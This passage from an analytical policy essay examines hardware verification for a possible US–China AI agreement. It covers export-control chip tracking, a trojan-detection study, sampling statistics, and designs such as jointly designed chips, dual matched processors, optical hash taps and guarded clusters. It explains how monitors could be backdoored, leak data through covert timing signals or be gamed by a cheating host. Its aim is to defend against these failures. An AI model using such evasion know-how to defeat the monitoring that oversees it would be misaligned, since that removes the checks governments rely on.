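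The bargaining explanation is harder to assess because the evidence for it is mostly timing. The regulator summoned Nvidia two days after American and Chinese officials finished a round of trade talks in Stockholm. The complaint may have given China something to trade, but the regulator would have made it at about the same time if it was only reacting to the White House's plan. Evidence that China had offered to drop the complaint in return for a concession would make the bargaining explanation much stronger.

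China probably discouraged most of these orders to support its domestic chips, while fear of American control made security a persuasive reason to give. The evidence isn't enough to separate these motives precisely. There is also little evidence of how much of the fear comes from past intelligence operations that rigged security products, since current American policy would be enough to produce it. The same problem arises in explaining Cisco's sales in China after 2013.

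### Buyers outside China

Other countries have more reason to accept American tracking because it helps them get the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on the condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Their acceptance suggests that they valued the chips more than they disliked American oversight, though they could not have bought comparable chips elsewhere without depending similarly on a foreign power.

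Nvidia's condition for new partners in Southeast Asia works in much the same way. A cloud company can refuse to enrol, but it then loses preferred access to the chips its business depends on. Fleet Intelligence already covered 100,000 processors on 30 November, so many operators had installed it before the wider requirement. However, the tool is free and helps them find idle or failing machines, and some of the processors may be in the United States, so enrolment is not clear evidence that foreign operators trust American tracking.

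Singapore's government has kept some distance from the American effort while cooperating with it. Its officials worked with the United States to inspect Megaspeed's premises in 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them. His objection to smuggling did not depend on trusting American chips. In Europe, according to TecnoAndroid, the new requirement raises questions for cloud companies about how the checks will work. That response is much milder than Beijing's, as one would expect, since the controls are not meant to exclude these customers.

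### Why a treaty chip is a different offer

China's reaction to export-control tracking is weak evidence of how it would react to a verification chip. The Chip Security Act is meant to keep American chips out of China, so China gains nothing from helping it succeed. Under an agreement on AI, however, China would accept checks on its own data centres in return for limits on American ones, and those limits might be worth some risk.

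Huizenga's 2026 amendment lets the US Commerce Department record where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not apply the bill's requirements to chips in the United States. A treaty chip would also differ by reporting to both governments about both countries. China could demand a part in designing and inspecting it, whereas nobody asked Beijing to approve Fleet Intelligence. China could therefore refuse to help the United States enforce its export rules and still accept mutual checks.

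A Gulf company's acceptance of American reporting requirements doesn't show that China would accept an American verification chip. The company wants to remain a customer and lacks a military rival's reasons to hide its activity from Washington.

Tracking could still make a treaty chip harder to sell. Export tracking and treaty verification would probably use the same technology, including the private key that identifies each chip and the software that answers a remote server. If China agreed to let its chips report for a treaty, the United States might use the same reports to find smuggled processors or choose which Chinese companies to penalise. China would then have a reason to hide chips from inspectors even if it was complying with the treaty. The parties could reduce this problem by giving the treaty system separate keys and forbidding either side to use its reports for export enforcement,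 but that ban would be difficult to verify once the other government had the reports.

Another obstacle is how quickly tracking went from optional to compulsory. Nvidia's software was a voluntary update in December 2025. By November 2026 it was required for many foreign customers, and Congress was close to mandating some form of monitoring. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what would prevent a verification chip from becoming compulsory too.

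American inspectors may also distrust Nvidia. Huang briefly resigned in November 2026 after admitting a relationship with a businesswoman whom US intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. The episode is not evidence that anyone tampered with Nvidia's chips, but senators who suspect the company of being too close to China may not accept its assurance that a verification chip in Shenzhen is reporting accurately.

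## Whether inspection and shared design can replace trust in the supplier

Nvidia's loyalties would matter much less if the Chinese and American governments could each inspect a verification chip and confirm what it does. They would have to establish that the design is sound, that the chips they receive match it, and that nobody alters the chips afterwards. Researchers have tested how well inspectors can match a chip to its design, but only on fairly old types of chip.

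### Comparing chips with their design files

In 2023 researchers in Germany and Belgium staged a contest to test how well microscope images expose hardware trojans. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a set of slides on the study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, describes how one team created differences between four chips and their design files, and another team looked for them. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, from 90 nanometres to the newest, 28 nanometres, which has the smallest parts.

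The researchers could not add a trojan to a finished chip, so they altered the design files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made ten tiny changes to the files for each one. If he removed a logic cell from a file, for example, the real chip appeared to contain an extra, undeclared one. (A logic cell is a standard block of circuitry that does one simple job, such as checking whether two inputs are both 1.) The people searching for the changes did not know what or where they were.

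The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software then lined up the pictures with the design file and compared each cell with others that had the same label.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
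| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. That chip also produced most of the false alarms, some caused by dust. An analyst can check 360 suspicious cells by eye, but at the same rate, a chip with a thousand times as many cells would have about 360,000 to check.

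In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same pictures with a better method and caught all 40 changes. But they found that some circuit changes would escape this kind of inspection in all four generations, and that the 28-nanometre chip was the most vulnerable. They attribute the problem more to the design of the cells than to the quality of the pictures, so a better microscope would only partly help, and they expect it to grow as parts shrink. Chip designers can avoid the cells hardest to tell apart. In the researchers' trial, this made a 28-nanometre design only 0.013 per cent larger, so a supplier that wanted others to be able to check its chips would have little reason not to do it.

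Neither study tested anything smaller than 28 nanometres, and Nvidia's AI processors are several generations ahead of that. Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres, so at that pace one microscope would need more than three years to image just its lowest layers. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and suggest stripping several copies of a chip to different depths at once, using more microscope beams, and scanning only the parts that matter for security. A separate verification chip would be much easier to inspect than the AI processor it monitors. If it covered 10 square millimetres, one microscope could image its lowest layers in about 16 days.

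### What a sample can catch

This method's main drawback is that it destroys the chip. X-rays could in principle image the wiring in three dimensions without damage, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes this research as early-stage. For now, inspectors can only take apart a sample and infer that the remaining chips are the same.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest sampling about one chip in 1,000. Suppose a supplier slips some altered chips into a large order. Each altered chip has a 999 in 1,000 chance of staying out of the sample. If there are n of them, the chance that they all stay out is 0.999^n, so the chance that the inspectors pick at least one is

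1 − 0.999^n

This works out at 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips but only about 10 per cent for 100.

Inspectors may pick an altered chip and fail to notice the alteration. Suppose they notice it half the time, which is how often the searchers in 2023 found a replaced cell on the 28-nanometre chip. Each inspected chip then has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the supplier, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.9995^n.

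| Altered chips | Chance of detection with perfect imaging | Chance if imaging misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 78% |
| 5,990 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column applies only if each miss happens by chance, such as when a speck of dust is on the wrong cell. If the supplier chooses a change that the images can't show, every altered chip will pass, and a larger sample won't help.

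The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the aim. A government that wants to hide a large training run would need thousands of chips that under-report, and inspecting a sample would probably catch at least one. Stealing a model takes far fewer, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough.

Assigning chips to customers at random would prevent anyone from steering a rigged batch to a chosen buyer. But suppose the supplier alters 100 chips out of a million, and a Chinese AI company receives 50,000 of the million. The company has a 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one altered chip. The sample that inspectors destroy for testing has only a 10 per cent chance of exposing the scheme. To have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, the inspectors would have to destroy about 3 per cent of all the chips.

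Even a 10 per cent risk of being caught might deter a government from rigging the chips if discovery would wreck an agreement it valued. However, American officials reportedly accepted a risk of this kind with the UN's relay stations in Iraq.

In addition to sampling, Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc in the factory, lock the manufacturing equipment so that it could make only the approved design, and have someone other than the manufacturer test every chip. They think an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get past all of these checks. They are probably right, but the factory's owner would first have to let both American and Chinese inspectors onto its production lines.

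These checks cannot reveal a flaw in the agreed design itself. Inspectors could take apart all million chips and find that every one matched the design file, but the chips would still carry the flaw, just as every faithful copy of Dual EC carried the flaw in NIST's standard. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design was clean and that any trojan arrived during manufacture or transport.

Inspectors who have approved a chip's design also need to check that the layout they see under a microscope does the same thing. Engineers describe the chip in something like a programming language, and software turns that description into a list of cells and then into a layout. Inspectors could run the software again, but according to Baker and colleagues it may not give the same result twice, and running it on a modern design can occupy between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores. They could instead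 work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as companies already do in patent disputes.

### A published design with a reason for every choice

To deal with flaws in the design, Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review, to be completed before manufacturing begins. The supplier would publish the circuits, the firmware and the plans for the tamper-proof enclosure. Experts from each state would examine them and ask why each part was designed that way and what the alternatives were. If the supplier could not justify a choice by the chip's intended function, the experts would treat it as a possible backdoor and ask for a replacement.

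They cite Dual EC as an example of the kind of weakness they fear. Their rule would have disqualified it as soon as Johnson said he was not allowed to publicly discuss another way of generating the point Q.

The other example, DES, is less convincing. DES contained look-up tables that IBM, its designer, did not fully explain, and many people suspected a backdoor. In the 1990s it emerged that IBM had chosen the tables to resist an attack that the public did not yet know about. The real weakness of DES was its short key, which anyone could see. A strict rule would have rejected good tables because the reason for them was secret. That drawback is acceptable in an agreement between rivals, who can't be expected to take a secret reason on trust.

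Dual EC was public and still became an American and an international standard, which is an obvious objection to relying on open design. Supporters of open design can reply that publication let outsiders find the problem. Shumow and Ferguson presented the backdoor 14 months after the standard came out, using only the published document. By contrast, researchers were still working out the secret NSA algorithm in Philips' terminal four decades later.

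The reply is right about detection, but the people who understood the flaw had no power to remove it. An agreement on AI could give each state's experts that power by requiring their consent before production starts. A minority of countries used similar power to block Simon and Speck at ISO.

Reviewers can also miss a flaw that has a plausible explanation. The shared counter in Juniper's firewalls looked like ordinary programming, whereas Dual EC's unexplained point was unusually conspicuous.

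Mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes of this kind. The developers of seL4, a small open-source operating system, proved that its code does what its specification requires. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification is safe. A programmer could prove that software implements Dual EC correctly, and the holder of the secret number could still predict its output.

Some components for an open design already exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on seL4 and on OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware, though they note that such projects have few resources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that open-source processors are far slower than leading AI hardware. An open design is therefore more realistic for a small processor that guards an AI chip than for the AI chip itself.

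Adapting a commercial security chip would be faster, but its makers probably did not design it to withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification.

### A new chip that both sides design

A state that still suspects a finished design could insist on designing a new chip jointly. Engineers from both sides would agree on what the chip must do and which attacks it must survive. They would then choose each part together, record their reasons, and keep only choices that neither side found suspicious. Britain and Norway built their information barrier in much the same way.

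Joint design gives the host state's experts a better chance of noticing a trick because they are present when someone proposes it. Kelsey, by contrast, received Dual EC's points ready-made from the NSA. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure that protects the chip from tampering may be the part that most needs a new design. Nobody can prove mathematically that an enclosure will always detect a drill, as they can prove properties of code and circuits.

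The two teams would have to share knowledge that their governments guard closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that verification hardware could require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that sharing this knowledge might advance a rival's capabilities. It adds that some designs avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on the details of the AI processor. If the joint chip only reads data from a standard cable, for instance, American engineers wouldn't need to explain how Nvidia's processor works.

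Joint design does not protect the chips during manufacture, so the parties would still need the same sampling and factory inspections as for a published American design. Joint design would also be slow, and a more experienced team could still hide something in the design from a less experienced one.

### Two processors that must agree

Rivals who can't work together could each build their own security processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains two, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All the data passes through both. The device releases the result if their outputs match and locks down if they differ.

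Suppose a device contains an American and a Chinese processor that both count the operations in a training run and are supposed to report only the total. The device releases a report only if both processors produce the same one. If the American processor adds a few stolen weights to its report, the Chinese processor's report won't contain them, and the device releases nothing. If the Chinese processor halves the total to hide a violation, the totals won't match. Each government only has to trust the processor from its own bloc. Other countries can trust the device too, as long as the two blocs don't collude.

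The comparison would not reveal a flaw in the shared specification. Two processors that used Dual EC with the same points and the same starting value would produce identical numbers, and whoever held the secret number could predict them. The blocs would still need to review the specification together, although they could inspect each other's circuits less closely.

Locking the device after a mismatch also creates a new danger. An American processor with a hidden trigger could be made to give a wrong answer, which would shut down the Chinese chip beside it and turn a safeguard against backdoors into a kill switch. The parties could avoid this by letting the AI chip keep running after a mismatch while they investigate, but a cheating host could then cause mismatches to stop the reports.

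Both blocs also have to trust the part that compares the outputs, whoever builds it. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's AI chips, because it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They would not have each bloc make the other's security processors, because the maker could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

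Duplicating the processors costs more, but perhaps not prohibitively. In the proposal's example, the cost of security rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a device between rival states, and the proposal leaves the technical details of connecting the processors for later work.

### External devices that both sides have vetted

The parties could attach separate monitors to the data centre instead of putting the checks inside or right beside the AI processor. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which copy some of the data that passes between machines, and analogue sensors, which measure things like power use. If China declares a group of chips idle but the sensors show them drawing full power, the inspectors know something is wrong.

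Both sides would first agree on the simplest possible device and publish its design. Chinese engineers would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and watch the assembly. They would then restrict what the devices could transmit once installed, for example by keeping them off the internet. The Americans would use manufacturers they trust, seal the devices and return to inspect some of the seals.

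A monitor like this can be built for security, whereas the maker of an AI processor has to compete on speed. The parties could also fit it to existing machines. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI processors at $30,000 each because their built-in security had failed would cost $120 billion. External monitors could also be used on Huawei's processors, which an American company can't equip with its own functions.

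Monitoring from outside is less precise, however. Baker and colleagues think it suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Keeping the margin of error small might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Engineers would also need to redesign proprietary hardware so that the most capable taps could connect to it.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes further and tries to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. With American inspectors and a Chinese data centre, the system would work roughly like this:

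1. An American tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. It turns the traffic into hashes, which don't reveal the data.
2. The tap sends out only the hashes, through an optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light so that both governments receive the same signal. Chinese engineers calculate the hashes from their own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
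3. The data stays in the Chinese data centre. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and ask to have the data behind them checked.
4. Chinese engineers load that data into a sealed facility on the site, which contains computers from both sides. Each side's computer confirms that the data matches the hashes and repeats the AI work to see whether it gives the recorded result.
5. The computers compare their conclusions, and a short verdict leaves the facility only if they agree.

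China can check everything the American tap sends, so it doesn't have to trust the tap. The tap records the hashes before anyone knows which data the inspectors will ask for, so the United States doesn't have to trust Chinese computers either. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the splitter, which is made of fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, Chinese equipment would turn the signal into electricity and back into light, then send it on at times the tap can't control. A second splitter would let the Americans confirm that the Chinese had not changed the contents. In 1988, Desmedt suggested a similar remedy for slow reports from treaty instruments.

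An American computer in the sealed facility could still leak one bit of information to the inspectors by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would leave them without a verdict. Cankaya would set a limit on such faults and investigate if either side exceeded it. Ten bits would have been enough to identify a missile silo in Simmons's example, but the weights of a large model run to trillions of bits, so nobody could steal them this way.

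The scheme depends heavily on guards and regular cable inspections, because the hashes will not reveal traffic that the host sends through an extra cable around the tap. It also requires the computers to reproduce AI results exactly, which is difficult because different hardware can round numbers differently. An honest fault could look like cheating, and the draft does not settle how the parties would tell the two apart. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent, but these are targets for a system nobody has built in full.

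### A computing site that both sides guard

The two governments could also build a separate data centre for checking each other's claims, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, while the host state would control the building around them and everything that left it.

Suppose China declares how it trained a model and brings the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training to the site. The inspectors pick a random stretch of the training, such as steps 40,000 to 40,100, and rerun it on their own computers. If the result is close enough to the copy China saved at step 40,100, they have good evidence for that part of the declaration. Cheaters may be able to fake records that pass this test, so the inspectors would also need other tests.

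Chinese guards would stop the inspectors from taking the model out of the building. They could surround the computers with metal mesh to block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave, and let only an agreed result out. Even if the computers were full of American backdoors, the stolen data could not leave the building. A bribed guard could let data out, but China already runs that risk in its own data centres.

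The arrangement is more awkward when China inspects the United States. Chinese inspectors would presumably want to bring Chinese processors, and American companies would have to convert their code to run on them. If the inspectors instead imitated an American processor in software, the work could take about 10,000 times as much computing, an expert told Baker and colleagues. The inspectors could use real American processors, but would have to worry that a hidden function in them makes false American records pass.

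Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon such a site could be ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre and simple monitoring hardware in ordinary ones. They judge that states can't yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, warning that it might take years of collaboration to make the chips trustworthy to both sides and that it is unclear what would be enough. It adds that several layers of ordinary security might make up for insecure chips.

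A neutral country would be a natural place for the site, but it would be safer for both governments to guard the building themselves than to rely on its location. Crypto AG was based in Switzerland while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

### Supplier, design and later changes

The proposals protect against different kinds of subversion. The table compares how well each would deal with a dishonest supplier, a flaw in the agreed design, and a change made after approval.

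| Proposal | Dishonest supplier | Flawed design | Later change | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published design with justified choices | Weak without sampling and factory checks | Good against unexplained choices, weaker against plausible mistakes | Weak unless both sides review updates | Some parts exist |
| New joint design | Weak without sampling and factory checks | Better, because both sides know the reasons | Weak unless both sides review updates | Probably years, with some loss of secrets |
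| Two matched processors | Good against false reports, but either supplier could cause a shutdown | Weak if the shared specification is flawed | Good unless the change affects both | Undemonstrated, perhaps 10% of the AI chip's cost |
| External devices with cross-checks | Good, because the host checks what leaves | Fairly good, because the devices are simple | Good if guards prevent tampering | Working draft, with a target below 10% |
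| Jointly guarded site | Good for the host, which controls the exits | Depends on the tests and the computers | Good if both sides control access | Probably a few years at least |

A published or jointly designed chip is most vulnerable to later changes, because it will almost certainly need new firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's usual authority to approve firmware, so that an American company could not update the chip alone. But a chip normally checks its own firmware when it starts, and malicious firmware might falsely report that it passed. Inspectors may therefore have to take apart a sample of chips again to read the firmware directly from memory.

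Cankaya's tap avoids most of this problem because it has no software to update. Its circuits do one fixed job, so an intruder in the supplier's network could not alter it the way someone altered Juniper's firewalls. But nobody can repair it remotely either, so if researchers find a flaw, engineers will have to visit every data centre and replace the taps. The computers in the sealed facility do need updates, because the rules and tests will change, but each government would update only its own.

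The last three proposals rely more on making backdoors useless than on finding every one. This is sensible, since the Swiss army's signals office couldn't determine whether even a single cipher machine had a backdoor. A Chinese engineer may be able to prove that an American device sent only the 32 bytes it was supposed to send, even if he can't prove that the device has no backdoor.

The research has received little funding so far. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. They think determined states could probably get around the technical methods until these have been developed much further and tested much more by people trying to defeat them.

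Smaller countries would benefit less from these protections. China can make its own processors, calculate its own hashes and send its own experts to a design review. A country without a chip industry would have to borrow someone else's equipment or rely on the US and China to watch each other. Relying on them may be reasonable when they are checking each other's training runs, but it is much less reassuring when the device is in the smaller country's own data centre and both would like to know what is there.
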